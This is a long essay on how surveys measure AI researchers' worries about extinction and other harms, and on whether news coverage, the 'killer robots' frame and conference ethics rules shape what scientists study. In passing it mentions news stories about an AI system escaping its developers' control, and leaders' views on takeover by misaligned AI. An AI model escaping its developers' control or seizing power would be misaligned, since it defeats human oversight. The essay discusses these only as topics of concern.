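Grace and colleagues found that 68.3% of respondents thought good outcomes from superhuman AI were more likely than bad ones. But 48% of those optimists, about a third of all respondents, also gave at least a 5% chance to an outcome as bad as extinction.

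### Why both results can be true

Suppose a researcher thinks there is a 5% chance that AI will cause extinction at some point, and is certain that criminals already use it to defraud pensioners. She may well write "scams" when the UCL team asks for the one thing that most worries her, and enter 5% when AI Impacts asks for the probability of extinction. Her answers are consistent, because likely, visible harms often worry people more than remote ones.

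The researchers in the AI Impacts survey, whose answers produced the 5% figure, were also very worried about ordinary harms, much like the UCL sample. Grace and colleagues asked them how much concern various scenarios deserve over the next thirty years. More than half chose "substantial" or "extreme" for six scenarios, including the spread of false information, authoritarian control of populations and worsening inequality. Deepfakes caused the most alarm, with 86% of researchers expressing concern, according to DailyAI, a news site. Respondents could give high ratings to as many scenarios as they liked, and at least a third thought each of the eleven deserved substantial or extreme concern, AI Impacts reports.

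The two surveys' results are still in some tension. A 5% chance of extinction, multiplied by the eight billion people alive, comes to 400 million expected deaths, far more than anyone expects from scams. A researcher who reasoned that way would name extinction as her top worry, but very few did. Either most researchers don't weigh dangers by multiplying, or they discount harms that may be many decades away, or they don't firmly believe the 5% figure. Because the surveys reached different people, only a survey that put both questions to the same researchers could separate these explanations.

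The last explanation matters most for the influence of the press, because a month of headlines should move a number somebody made up on the spot more easily than a firm belief.

### How much the wording matters

There is good evidence that many of these numbers depend on how the question is asked. Grace and colleagues randomly split their sample and asked each half about the same thing in a different way, so differences between the halves' answers come from the questions.

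Some researchers estimated when machines could do every *task* better and more cheaply than human workers, and their combined forecast gave a 50% chance by 2047. Others estimated the same for every *occupation*, and their forecast was 2116. An occupation is roughly a bundle of tasks, so the dates should be close, yet they are 69 years apart. Grace and colleagues suggest that people may think of physical work when they hear "occupation", or that answering questions about truck drivers, surgeons and other workers changed how respondents thought about automation.

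Researchers' forecasts of when machines will beat people at every task depended on how the question was asked. Those given a probability and asked for a year put the 50% point 17 years away, while those given a year and asked for a probability put it 34 years away.

Answers to the extinction questions were also inconsistent. One of the two narrower versions, which add a mechanism or a time limit, had a median of 10%, twice the median for the plain version. Any extinction that fits the narrower description also fits the plain one, so a consistent person would not give the narrower version a higher probability. Different people answered each version, but they were assigned at random, so the most likely reason for the gap is that a more specific story felt more plausible. Similarly, a news report that describes how an AI system escapes its developers' control may raise readers' estimates more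 than a general warning that AI is dangerous.

The sharpest example comes from a 2023 forecasting study by Ezra Karger and colleagues, separate from the AI Impacts survey. Some respondents read examples of rare events, such as the 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and then gave their own estimates in the form "1 in X". Their extinction probabilities were nearly a million times lower than those from the usual question. In AI Impacts' *FAQ*, a 2025 reply to critics, Grace doubts that this finding undermines the 5%. She argues that someone whose real estimate was 0.0001%, and who felt obliged to type a whole number, would type 0 or 1, whereas many respondents gave 10% or far more. She also says she knows of only one observation of the effect. Her argument shows that rounding didn't produce the 5%, but not that respondents would stick to that figure after seeing examples of small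 risks.

Offering researchers a list of harms also affects their answers. The UCL team gave its respondents both an open-ended question and a list of harms taken from a 2023 survey of the British public. Researchers' top three choices from the list were disinformation, use of data without consent and cybercrime, but only 4.0% mentioned privacy in answer to the open-ended question. Many researchers evidently care about the use of personal data when a list includes it but don't think of it first.

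Members of the British public chose the same top three harms. This surprised the UCL team, who had expected the researchers' opinions to be very different. The two groups may have agreed because they learn about AI's harms from the same news, or because those three harms are the most obvious ones.

### The argument over the AI Impacts survey

Several AI researchers objected to the survey when AI Impacts published the results in January 2024. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, says in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* that he read the questions and declined to take part. Some questions required respondents to assume that machines would one day outperform people at everything, which not every researcher accepts, and he thinks almost any answer to such questions could support an alarming conclusion.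 Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher in Amsterdam, took part and regretted it because the questions didn't specify how AI would kill everyone. Margaret Mitchell of the AI company Hugging Face objected that the list of venues left out the main conferences on AI and ethics. Others objected that AI Impacts has taken funding from organisations linked to effective altruism, a movement that treats AI as a leading threat to humanity's survival.

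In a related criticism, O'Donovan and colleagues argue that asking researchers for forecasts treats them as experts on the future and hides how uncertain and varied their views are.

Grace replied to Scientific American that a survey about extinction needn't crowd out surveys about other things, and that it matters whether most researchers think the risk is real. Her longer defence in the *FAQ* is mostly about who answered. The invitation described the topic only as "the future of AI progress", so people worried about extinction had no special reason to open it. About 15% of those invited responded, and 95% of those who answered any question finished the survey. She says the UCL survey had a response rate of 4%, reported no effort to reduce or measure non-response bias, and dropped a fifth of the completed responses.

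Her best evidence that activists did not produce the 5% median by flooding the survey comes from respondents who had hardly thought about the subject. AI Impacts asked how much thought respondents had given to the social effects of smarter-than-human machines, and those who answered "very little" or "a little" had the same median as everyone else.

The same result also supports the critics. If people who can barely remember thinking about a question give the same answer as everyone else, the answer may be a reflex. Dietterich makes this point when he doubts that most respondents carry out a careful risk analysis. Grace's partial reply is that researchers who had thought about the subject a lot gave similar or somewhat higher numbers. But *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), a survey of AI experts, found that many of them have had little exposure to the basic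 concepts of AI safety, so "a lot of thought" may not mean much study.

Agenda-setting theory predicts that news has the most influence on unfamiliar topics, but press coverage may not explain the 5% median for "extremely bad" outcomes in the AI Impacts survey. The researchers did their fieldwork a few months after two widely publicised open letters about the dangers of AI, but the median was already 5% in 2016, when AI doom was a much rarer subject.

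Grace concedes that nobody knows how much of the 5% is about people dying, because the question joins extinction to "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". Some respondents wrote in comments that they had other disasters in mind.

### How surveys become headlines

News coverage of the results mostly dropped that distinction. Gizmodo's *Researchers Say There’s a 5% Chance That AI Will Cause Human Extinction* presented the median estimate as the researchers' shared view, left out disempowerment and said that AI might "wipe out humanity". A reporter could have led with the same paper's finding on deepfakes, which alarmed far more of the respondents.

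TIME's profile *Katja Grace*, from its 2024 list of influential people in AI, summarizes the surveys as showing that researchers "all agree on the need to prioritize AI safety research". Grace and colleagues reported broad agreement, but not unanimity. The *Media* page of Grace's website lists more than a hundred appearances by her or her work, including a 2025 article in *The Times* headlined "Experts predict AI will lead to the extinction of humanity". The article may also have drawn on other sources, but the surveys' median estimate of 5% means the typical respondent thought this outcome was unlikely.

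The UCL team's work became the opposite kind of story. Karanam answers the question in the article's headline, whether AI researchers are concerned about the existential threat, with "Our survey suggests not". Both teams had dozens of results, but in each case the one that spread was about extinction.

Practitioners' survey answers became news coverage, which practitioners also read, so influence may run in both directions. A robotics researcher who reads that her colleagues put the chance of extinction at 5% may take that as the normal view in her profession and give a similar answer in the next survey. Nobody has tested whether this happens. An experimenter could do so fairly cheaply by showing the headline to a random half of the respondents before asking the question.

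### What specialists in AI risk think

Most people in the two big surveys don't study the dangers of AI for a living. A later study, *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), surveyed people who do. It used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously over several rounds and can revise their answers after reading one another's answers and reasons. Between September and November 2025, 272 experts from 37 countries, including AI researchers, policy advisers and governance specialists, considered 24 risks from the MIT AI Risk Repository.

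Each expert picked the three risks that concerned them most for the next five years:

| Risk | Share of experts who put it in their top three |
|---|---|
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 26.8% |
| Concentration of power | 23.5% |
| Disinformation and influence | 22.1% |
| Loss of a shared sense of reality | 21.6% |
| Dangerous AI capabilities | 21.6% |

No risk was picked by a majority of the experts, even though they think about AI risk professionally and had seen one another's arguments. Just over a quarter of them picked the leading risk, about twice the 12.5% that each of the 24 risks would have averaged if they had picked at random.

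The same experts were much more alarmed when they gave probabilities. For 18 of the 24 risks, they put the chance of a catastrophe within five years at 10% or more if governments and companies carry on as they are. A catastrophe meant, for example, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses, which is far short of extinction. The definition matters a great deal. Forecasting tournaments that set the bar at 800 million deaths gave estimates of 0.01% to 0.35% by 2030. Saeri and colleagues warn that people who volunteer for a study of AI risk may be more worried than most experts, and that the experts in this one rated the likelihood only of risks within their own fields.

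People who knew a risk well rated its severity, but everyone could choose any risk for their top three. Overreliance on AI ranked eighth among the top concerns but only twentieth for severity, which gives a small clue about salience. Saeri and colleagues suggest that experts may have reasons for concern that the severity scale misses, or that risks outside their own expertise may be more salient to them. The second explanation would fit agenda-setting theory, but the study did not measure what the experts had read, so the press is only one possible source of that salience.

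In February 2026, attendees at that year's Summit on Existential Security, a meeting for leaders in AI safety and related work, told the organisers how likely they thought human extinction or permanent disempowerment was before 2100. Among the 59 who agreed to share their answers, the median was 25% and answers ranged from 5% to 95%. The organisers had invited people because they work on these risks, so the median doesn't represent the views of AI researchers in general.

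When asked where their community should put more effort, 73% of these leaders chose the danger of people using AI to seize power, for instance to set up a permanent dictatorship. They leaned slightly towards spending less on takeover by misaligned AI. Technical safety research ranked tenth of fourteen areas for significant new investment, with 15% choosing it. The question was about additional effort, and some probably thought alignment already had enough. Even so, high estimates of existential risk didn't translate into a call for more alignment research, so alarm about AI isn't necessarily a sign of support for that work.

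*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* reports that people who had chosen to attend a Harvard event on the subject gave a median answer of around 50% to a version of the AI Impacts question before the event. With fairly similar wording, the median runs from 5% among researchers at large to 25% among safety leaders and about 50% among the Harvard audience, and most of that spread comes from differences in who was asked.

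Interviews have the same weakness. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) is based on interviews with 25 leading researchers in August and September 2025, and 20 of them identified the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks. But that was the subject of the interviews, and the researchers may have put many other risks in the same category. Academics were more sceptical than people at the leading companies that progress would become explosive, which fits the split over AGI in the UCL survey.

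### Newer surveys

All of these answers predate September 2026, when a researcher's resignation from Anthropic set off the extinction panic. That month, Chivers (2026) reported in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* that leading figures in the field had backed the warning. AI Impacts ran its next survey wave in 2024, also long before the panic, and has published it as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, whose subtitle describes advanced AI as "uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought".

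The first evidence of researchers' opinions since then is a survey that Sandle (2026) described on 7 November in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*. More than half of the AI researchers surveyed favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced systems. Sandle takes this as a sign that unease has spread beyond a small group of safety campaigners, and it may have. But researchers might want a slowdown because they fear extinction, worry about their students' jobs, or resent a handful of companies setting the pace. Nobody has yet asked researchers the UCL team's open-ended question again, so we can't tell how many would now write "extinction".

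## How news coverage can change what scientists study

Biology and medicine offer better evidence of the news's influence than one-off surveys of AI researchers, because large databases index their journals, so anyone can count what scientists published before and after a topic made headlines. These counts directly measure what scientists prioritized in practice, but not what they thought.

### Counting papers before and after the headlines

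In *Correlations between the selection of topics by news media and scientific journals*, Leidecker-Sandmann, Koppers and Lehmkuhl (2023) identified 1,068 scientific papers from August 2014 to July 2018 that at least 100 online news outlets had mentioned. Only one or two papers in 10,000 get that much coverage. Of the 1,068 papers, 983 were in PubMed, a database that mostly covers biology and medicine and can list articles with wording similar to a given paper's. The team counted the similar articles that journals published in the two years before and the two years after each widely covered paper, and corrected for PubMed's overall growth.

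In 59% of cases, journals published more on the topic after the coverage than before. If coverage and later research were unrelated, the figure should be about 50%. The median increase was 21%, but this is only roughly two extra papers in two years, because the typical topic had only about eleven similar articles to start with.

The matching was also rough. When the researchers manually checked PubMed's lists for two of the papers, only about half of the "similar" articles dealt with the same topic. Random errors like these would tend to hide a real effect rather than create a false one.

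The most extreme cases had little to do with journalism. The ten papers whose topics grew most all concerned the Zika virus, which the World Health Organization declared an international emergency in February 2016. Research on those topics became 65 to 199 times as frequent. Zika papers published in 2017 and 2018, after the emergency had passed, were also among the ten whose topics declined most. Research seems to have risen and fallen with the disease.

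Leidecker-Sandmann and colleagues discuss two explanations for the overall rise. According to the publicity hypothesis, news coverage brings a topic more attention from scientists than it would otherwise get. According to the earmark hypothesis, journalists and scientists independently pick the same topics because both look for findings that are true, new and important to society.

Suppose a newspaper covers a new method for detecting fake videos, and the number of papers on detection doubles over the next two years. This could be publicity, if researchers read the story, or heard their deans talk about it, and moved into the area. It could also be earmarking, if the reporter chose the paper because fake videos were spreading before an election, and several laboratories had already started work for the same reason. In that case, the number of papers would have doubled even without the story.

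The team also compared heavily covered papers in *Nature* and *Science* with 4,824 papers in the same journals that got little coverage. The median topic grew by 12% in the first group and shrank by 15% in the second. This suggests that publication in a famous journal is not enough to make a topic grow. But the gap doesn't show whether coverage caused the growth, because reporters who are good at spotting rising topics would produce it even if their coverage had no influence on scientists.

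*Attention boost through media coverage?*, an earlier paper on the same data, suggested that journalism can sometimes set the agenda for scientific journals, while the published version treats the results as evidence for earmarking. The published version also calls the distinction secondary, since the two sets of topics go together either way. But whether headlines change research depends on that distinction, and the researchers agree that it would take an experiment to prove an effect.

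### The 1978 newspaper strike

A labour dispute created something close to an experiment on how news coverage affects science. David Phillips, a sociologist at the University of California, San Diego, and three collaborators used it in a 1991 study of medical research, described in a university press release (UCSD, 1991). They first compared 1979 articles in the *New England Journal of Medicine* that *The New York Times* had covered with articles of the same type, from the same issue, that it had not. The covered articles received 73% more citations from other scientists in the first year after publication, and they stayed ahead in each of the ten years that Phillips followed.

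This is only a correlation, since the newspaper's reporters may simply have been good at spotting important medicine. But from August to November 1978, a strike stopped the *Times* from selling copies. The staff still produced a reduced edition for the record, so journalists kept choosing medical articles to cover while the public couldn't read the coverage. If the reporters' good judgement explained the extra citations, the articles they chose during the strike should also have been cited more than other articles in the same journal. They were not, and Phillips concluded that the coverage itself had drawn scientists' attention.

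In his account, researchers face far more findings than they can read, and newspaper stories help determine which ones they notice. A story may reach a doctor before the journal does, draw a regular subscriber's attention to an article a second time, or lead someone who never opens the journal to look up the article.

There are several reasons to be cautious about this result. Three months of one journal's issues contain few articles that a newspaper would cover, so chance could have hidden a modest advantage among the strike articles. A citation also doesn't show that a doctor changed what she studies, because she may have added it to a paper she was already writing. And in 1978 scientists had few quick ways to hear about new work outside their speciality, whereas AI researchers now share papers online within hours of their release. Leidecker-Sandmann and colleagues think social media and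 journalism are so entangled that separating their effects may be impossible.

The content of the coverage differs too. The *Times* was reporting particular medical findings, and interested readers could look up the papers. A story about killer robots or mass unemployment often has no paper behind it, so it could affect research only through the general impression it leaves.

The strike shows how researchers could test for this effect in AI. Newspapers sometimes prepare a story about an AI paper and then drop it because bigger news breaks. If editors shared their records, researchers could compare the papers whose stories were dropped with those whose stories ran.

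### Bao's survey of AI scientists

The most direct evidence on AI practitioners comes from a University of Wisconsin–Madison doctoral dissertation, *Scientists' Perspectives on the Social Impacts and Regulations of Artificial Intelligence* (Bao, 2022). Bao asked AI scientists how closely they followed the news and how risky they thought AI was. Unlike the studies of medical journals, the dissertation relates news to what scientists believe and does not examine what they publish.

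In March and April 2022, several months before ChatGPT came out, Bao emailed 29,655 people at US institutions who had been the contact author on an AI-related paper between 2010 and 2020. About 8% responded. Bao excluded respondents who worked in the arts and humanities or whose work had nothing to do with AI, which left 2,199.

They rated how likely AI was to cause each of several harms, from 1 (not at all likely) to 7 (certain). Bao's score for perceived risk is the average rating of four harms: worsening inequality, giving some people too much power, threatening personal liberties and displacing workers. The score leaves out extinction and weapons, so job losses are the only one of the three news frames it covers. The average score was 4.8.

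Respondents also rated how much attention they paid to political news and to science news, from 1 (none) to 5 (a lot). Political news meant stories about government and international affairs, and science news included the ethics and regulation of new technology. Bao did not ask how many stories about AI respondents had seen.

Scientists who paid more attention to political news saw more risk. The standardized coefficient was .16, with both quantities measured in standard deviations, which describe how widely people's answers spread around the average. One standard deviation was 0.9 points for attention to political news and 1.1 points for perceived risk. So if two scientists match on everything else Bao measured, and one scores 0.9 points higher on attention to political news, her risk score will on average be about 0.18 points higher (0.16 × 1.1) on the seven-point scale. A scientist who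 follows politics "a lot" would score about three-quarters of a point higher than a similar colleague who ignores it. For science news, the coefficient was .07, less than half as large.

These differences are small, though political news was the strongest single predictor in the model. Social conservatism came next, at −.11, and more socially conservative scientists saw less risk.

Bao also calculated how much of the variation in scientists' risk scores the model could account for, adding one group of factors at a time:

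| Factors | Share of variation explained |
|---|---|
| Perceived benefits of AI | 0.8% |
| Age and gender | 0.6% |
| Political ideology and attitudes to scientific authority | 4.6% |
| Attention to political and science news | 3.5% |
| Research field and collaboration | 0.7% |
| Everything the model leaves out | 89.8% |

The model therefore explains only about a tenth of the variation in how much risk scientists see, and news attention accounts for about a third of that tenth. Bao added the news questions after the questions about values, so any variation that both could explain was attributed to values. The two would overlap if, for example, liberal scientists follow politics more closely. A different order could have given news a somewhat larger share.

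These findings don't show that news made anyone more worried. A scientist who already fears that AI will concentrate power has good reason to follow politics. Or a trait such as a strong interest in social justice may lead someone both to read about government and to worry about inequality. Bao's model controls for political ideology, age, gender and field, but not for traits the survey didn't measure. Separating these possibilities would require surveying the same scientists repeatedly or randomly assigning some of them to read more news.

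The survey's timing may also matter, because it went out while the news was covering the use of AI in the war in Ukraine. But Bao found that early and late respondents paid similar attention to political and science news.

Scientists who followed political news closely saw more danger in AI, but attention to political news had no detectable relationship with how beneficial they thought AI would be. Those who followed it closely were therefore more likely to see both danger and benefits than to be simply enthusiastic.

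Bao, Mikhaila Calice and Dominique Brossard published a later analysis in the *Journal of Risk Research* in 2025 that grouped the scientists differently from the dissertation. In the dissertation, 21% were sceptical, meaning they saw high risks and low benefits, and 9% were ambiguous, with middling scores on both. In the journal article, these shares were 9.5% and 28.8%, according to O'Donovan and colleagues. The ambivalent group, who saw high risks and high benefits, stayed at about 41%. The two analyses seem to have used different statistical techniques to sort respondents, and the number of AI sceptics evidently depends a good deal on the technique. This doesn't affect the dissertation's coefficients for news attention, which are based on respondents' scores rather than the groups.

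Even if news makes scientists see more risk, their work may not change. Bao asked respondents how likely they were to bring ideas from the social sciences into their own AI research, and their answers depended on their attitudes to social science and to working across disciplines. Perceived risks and benefits mattered when respondents predicted what *most* AI scientists would do. Scientists who grow more worried may therefore mainly expect their colleagues, rather than themselves, to change their work.

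### From media coverage to conference rules

News coverage can also affect research by influencing journals, as seems to have happened with Zika. *Attention boost through media coverage?*, a case study by Dumas-Mallet and colleagues, reports that six major biomedical journals published significantly more on the virus after coverage peaked in 2016. They also accepted Zika papers much faster, with no such change for other papers in the same issues. But an epidemic is a good reason to publish more and faster even without news coverage, so this too could be earmarking.

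In computer science, one group proposed making media coverage an explicit test. Hecht, Wilcox and colleagues (2021) reproduce the proposal in *It's Time to Do Something*. It first appeared in March 2018 on the blog of the Future of Computing Academy, part of the Association for Computing Machinery, a large professional society. They complained that computer scientists described the benefits of their inventions but ignored the harms, which anyone could see from "one glance at the news". They wanted peer reviewers to insist that papers and grant proposals discuss all reasonable impacts, negative as well as positive.

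Reviewers would then need some idea of what counted as "reasonable". As a starting point, the group suggested that papers address any relevant harm that had received "significant media coverage". Articles in reputable outlets could also serve as evidence that an impact was real. The group wanted technology journalists to ask the same questions about products and papers that never go through peer review, and it thought the press was often well ahead of computer scientists on the subject.

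Under this test, someone who invented a better video generator in 2018 would have had to discuss deepfakes and democracy, because newspapers were covering both heavily. A researcher whose system slowly eroded people's privacy in a way no reporter had noticed might not have had to write anything. The group chose the threshold to make the field more accountable to the public and to go easy on authors at first, and it expected formal guidelines to follow. Until then, researchers could have left out any risk that the news had not covered.

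Other parts of the proposal went further than adding a paragraph to the end of a paper. The group wanted reviewers to be very critical of grant applications whose likely harms outweighed their benefits. It still supported publishing harmful but rigorous papers, but it thought a scientist who kept choosing antisocial projects should find it harder to get a job or tenure. Those measures could have changed revealed priorities because they would have affected funding and careers.

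Two years later, NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, became the first major test of the idea when it required every paper submitted in 2020 to include a statement of its broader impact, good and bad. Nanayakkara, Hullman and Diakopoulos (2021) say in *Unpacking the Expressed Consequences of AI Research in Broader Impact Statements* that the requirement "mirrored" the ACM group's call. The resemblance was intentional, since the conference's website sent authors to the proposal and to a writing guide by Hecht.

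The NeurIPS call for papers left out the proposal's media test, asking authors to address ethical aspects and future consequences for society but not to look at the news. The organisers justified the requirement by the field's growing impact on society, according to *Institutionalising Ethics in AI through Broader Impact Requirements* (2021). News coverage may have helped convince them of that impact, but so may their colleagues' research on biased algorithms. The influence of news coverage is therefore clear in the proposal but much less clear in the requirement.

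Enforcement was light. Organisers promised not to reject a paper solely because of its statement, though reviewers could flag ethical problems. The conference sent 13 papers with strong technical reviews to ethics advisers, then rejected four and accepted seven on condition that their authors rewrote the statement or removed problematic data.

### What authors wrote when they had to

Ashurst, Hine and colleagues (2021), in *AI Ethics Statements*, collected the statements from all 1,898 accepted papers. The statements averaged 169 words. Around 10% of papers in effect opted out, some by writing only "Not applicable", which the rules allowed. A quarter of theory papers opted out, compared with 2% of papers on applications. The longest statement, at 4,337 words, came with OpenAI's paper on GPT-3, a forerunner of the models behind ChatGPT.

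Privacy, fairness, robustness and safety were common themes. Authors also tended to emphasize the positive. Statements contained an average of 4.6 synonyms of "positive" and 3.6 of "negative", though this crude word count ignores context.

Nanayakkara and colleagues read 300 of the statements closely and grouped their contents by theme. Besides bias and privacy, authors wrote about jobs, the environment, and the efficiency and robustness of their systems. Some went into detail, such as a team that worked through its method's consequences for parole decisions. Others described only benefits or said the effects would depend on how people used the work. Neither analysis lists extinction or autonomous weapons among its main themes, although "safety" could include some concerns of that sort.

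By 2020, both the news and a large body of academic research had covered bias and privacy, so the themes alone can't show where authors found them. The length of the statements counts against a strong media effect. Early that year, American news stories on facial recognition focused on surveillance and racial bias, according to research that Bao cites. If coverage prompted authors to reflect, statements in computer vision, the field that includes facial recognition, should have been long. They averaged 166 words, slightly below the conference average, while statements in papers on human language averaged 223 words even without GPT-3's. This is only a hint, because length is a poor measure of quality and most vision papers have nothing to do with faces.

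Because the ACM group advises citing reputable media, a better test would be to count how many statements cite news reports. Researchers could then check whether authors wrote more about the harms that reporters had covered in the months before the deadline than about other harms.

The statements may also not have had much thought put into them. Nanayakkara and colleagues cite *Like a Researcher Stating Broader Impact For the Very First Time* (2020), a small survey of 50 researchers, most of whom had submitted papers to the conference. It found "nonchalance" about the requirement and a feeling that it was a burden, though most had spent less than two hours on it. Researchers also write the statement after the research is finished. It can show which harms come to mind when a conference requires one, but the paper's topic is already fixed by then.

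In 2021, after authors asked for more guidance and flexibility, NeurIPS replaced the separate statement with a checklist that included a question about negative impacts. The checklist still includes a version of that question. *Learning Biological Hierarchies in Single-Cell Foundation Models* (2026), a paper about AI models of living cells, reproduces the checklist, answers yes to the question, and refers readers to an appendix.

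The ACM group had predicted that some authors would paste in stock phrases, but argued that even these would be better than silence. *Ethics Statements in AI Music Papers* (2025) is more critical of such boilerplate. To show the difference, it includes two ethics statements about itself, one made of boilerplate and one that discusses the paper's own possible harms. One harm listed in the second is that the paper might encourage more researchers to write useless statements.

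Studies that follow papers over time are more promising for understanding influence. *Governing AI Research Through Peer Review* (2026) examines how reviewers' ethics flags affect papers as they are resubmitted. Comparing versions could show whether a rule changes the research or only what the paper says about it.

News coverage may influence which harms computing researchers study. Many of them see the value of thinking about harms in advance but tend to deal with them "only in hindsight", according to *The Case for Anticipating Undesirable Consequences of Computing Innovations*. By then, newspapers may well have reported on a harm.

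### Funders, recruits, employers and regulators

News coverage could also change a field's research by changing who funds it, who joins the field, who manages the work or what the law requires. Each of these changes would leave different evidence.

New grants for AI safety followed the heavy coverage of 2014–15, but that doesn't prove the coverage prompted them. Better evidence would come from funders' internal records, such as memos arguing for a programme. To find out whether the money changed anyone's work, researchers could compare applicants who narrowly won a grant with those who narrowly missed one. If the unsuccessful applicants studied the same danger anyway, the money probably didn't change what the winners studied.

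Knowing researchers' own preferences helps to interpret changes in what they study. When O'Donovan and colleagues asked AI researchers how government funding should change, respondents clearly favoured health care and education and were much less enthusiastic about military AI. If papers on military AI multiplied after a defence ministry launched a programme, the programme's funding would be a likelier explanation than researchers' own preferences.

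Students choose a speciality early and often stay in it for decades, so news coverage that changed only a few choices could have a lasting effect. Coverage could also turn people away from a field, and the number of US computing students has been falling amid warnings about programming jobs. Departments could ask new doctoral students what first drew them to their topic, but people are bad at remembering this. Comparing personal statements that applicants wrote just before and just after a wave of coverage would be more reliable. The extinction panic of September 2026 came shortly before many doctoral programmes' deadlines, so this year's statements are worth keeping.

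**Employers.** Most AI researchers in O'Donovan and colleagues' survey agreed that the technology industry plays too big a role in setting research priorities. If they are right, news coverage may matter most when it reaches a few executives and their press officers. Hecht and colleagues praise a post in which two Facebook researchers discussed whether social media was bad for its users. A technology outlet called the post "quietly groundbreaking". Only internal records could confirm whether critical coverage led Facebook to publish it. Outside researchers could track job advertisements at a company featured in a damaging story and at a similar rival that was not, but lawsuits and lost customers might explain a burst of hiring better than the story itself.

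Lawmakers respond to public concern, and a law that requires AI companies to test their systems creates work for people who can design the tests. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) argues that campaigns to make issues such as civil rights, climate change and gun rights more salient have repeatedly pushed them onto the political agenda. It also describes opposing pressure, including new political committees that aim to elect American legislators inclined to avoid regulating AI.

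If coverage influenced a law, hearings and official reports would refer to particular stories. The law's effect on research is easier to test, because places with the same headlines often have different laws. If people in two neighbouring countries read the same stories about chatbots and only one country made safety testing compulsory, a rise in testing research there alone would suggest that the law mattered more than the stories. Coverage could still have mattered by helping the law to pass.

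## "Killer robots" and research on autonomous weapons

In 2012 Human Rights Watch published a report opposing weapons that choose and attack targets without human involvement, with "killer robots" in its title. Mary Wareham, who coordinated the campaign for a ban, admitted that the phrase was there "to be provocative and get attention", according to Nextgov's *So What Exactly Is a 'Killer Robot'?* (2014). It also put officials in an awkward position because, she said, "no government wants to be seen as pro-killer-robot".

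Campaigners chose the "killer robots" frame on purpose, so there is a good record of what they hoped it would do. Researchers' responses are also well recorded, since thousands signed letters and some joined boycotts or protested against their employers. These actions reveal priorities more directly than survey answers do, although they mostly show what people refuse to work on.

### Researchers raised the problem first

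Robotics professor Noel Sharkey was telling reporters in 2008 that he saw no way for autonomous robots to distinguish combatants from civilians, as the laws of war require. He then co-founded the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, a network of scientists and philosophers. Political scientist Charli Carpenter describes this in *The SkyNet factor* (Good Authority, 2014).

When the committee asked disarmament groups for help, the groups refused. The press had been using *Terminator* and *Battlestar Galactica* references in stories about military robots since at least 2007, and the groups feared that the public would treat the issue as science fiction. They didn't launch a campaign until 2013, six years after scientists had begun to raise the alarm. If Carpenter is right, the image of hostile machines at first delayed action on autonomous weapons. Her evidence comes from interviewing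 campaigners and attending their events, the same methods as in *Rethinking the Political / -Science- / Fiction Nexus* (2016), and the campaigners may remember their reasons as simpler than they were.

Once the groups took up the issue, they adopted "killer robots", the phrase that had put them off. Marc Garlasco, a veteran of earlier disarmament campaigns, compared this to wearing an insult as armour. Campaigners used the phrase in press releases, but with governments they talked about "fully autonomous weapons" and "meaningful human control". When governments discussed the subject at the United Nations in Geneva in May 2014, the speakers who brought up science fiction were defenders of the weapons trying to dismiss the campaign as hype. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots (2020) later advised its members to frame its goal positively, as keeping meaningful human control over weapons.

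*Stopping 'Killer Robots'* (Sauer, 2016) reports that more than 3,000 AI and robotics researchers signed an open letter in 2015 warning of a "military AI arms race". The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on existential risk, published it. The letter referred to autonomous weapons rather than killer robots. It argued, among other things, that if some researchers built AI weapons, they could tarnish the field and cause a public backlash that would deprive society of AI's benefits. At least some of the signatories, then, were thinking about AI's public image.

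Two years later, the Institute and Stuart Russell, an AI researcher at Berkeley, released *Slaughterbots*, a short film in which palm-sized drones find people by their faces and kill them with small explosive charges. The film looks like science fiction, but its drones do what their operators want, so it uses "killer robots" in the arms-control sense, in which the danger comes from the people who deploy the machines.

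### Does the label change opinion?

Critics accused the campaign of using its name to frighten people. Several experiments, all on the general public, have examined this. They test the early steps between media coverage and research, but don't directly measure what practitioners study.

In 2013 Carpenter surveyed 1,000 US citizens and described the result on the politics blog Duck of Minerva. One question asked half of them about autonomous weapons in dry military language and the other half about "lethal robots". Another referred to either the "Campaign to Stop Killer Robots" or a campaign to ban fully autonomous weapons. The wording made almost no difference. Overall, 55% of respondents opposed the weapons, and 39% of all respondents were strongly opposed. With 500 people per version, the survey could easily have missed a difference of five percentage points, but it would have detected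 a large one.

Respondents who followed the news closely were more likely to oppose autonomous weapons. This may reflect the kind of person who follows the news, as may Bao's finding that AI scientists who followed political news saw more risk in AI.

Carpenter and her colleague Kevin Young then studied the influence of science fiction, in work they summarise for Good Authority. They asked a representative sample of 1,000 Americans which of several hit films and television series they had seen, including some about killer robots. To test whether memories of these stories caused opposition to autonomous weapons, they put the film questions to half the sample before asking about the weapons and to the other half afterwards. The first group was no more opposed than the second, and the label again had no significant effect. However, people who had seen a lot of science fiction were more opposed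 to the weapons than other people, especially when the film questions came first.

The design closely matches Carpenter's 2013 survey, and the two analyses may well use the same respondents, so the second does not independently confirm the first.

Michael Horowitz, a political scientist at the University of Pennsylvania, varied the arguments for the weapons rather than their name. Among respondents given no context, 48% opposed autonomous weapons, 38% supported them and 15% were unsure. Support was higher among those who read that the weapons would protect American troops or were more effective than the alternatives. In Duck of Minerva's *How Not to Measure the Public Conscience* (2016), Carpenter objected that Horowitz gave respondents only reasons to favor the weapons, and that no version described a robot malfunctioning or killing civilians. In her view, he had measured how far people's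 answers could be pushed rather than what they believe.

In *Building social science knowledge on public attitudes and autonomous weapons*, Horowitz (2016) replied that her survey had already shown that people start out opposed, so the more informative test was whether arguments in favour could change their minds. He expected arguments against the weapons to increase opposition. He also pointed out that most people know little about the subject and that politicians and campaigners will frame it for them anyway. The two disagree about how to measure public conscience, but their results are consistent. People's answers changed with what they read about the weapons but not with the name used for them.

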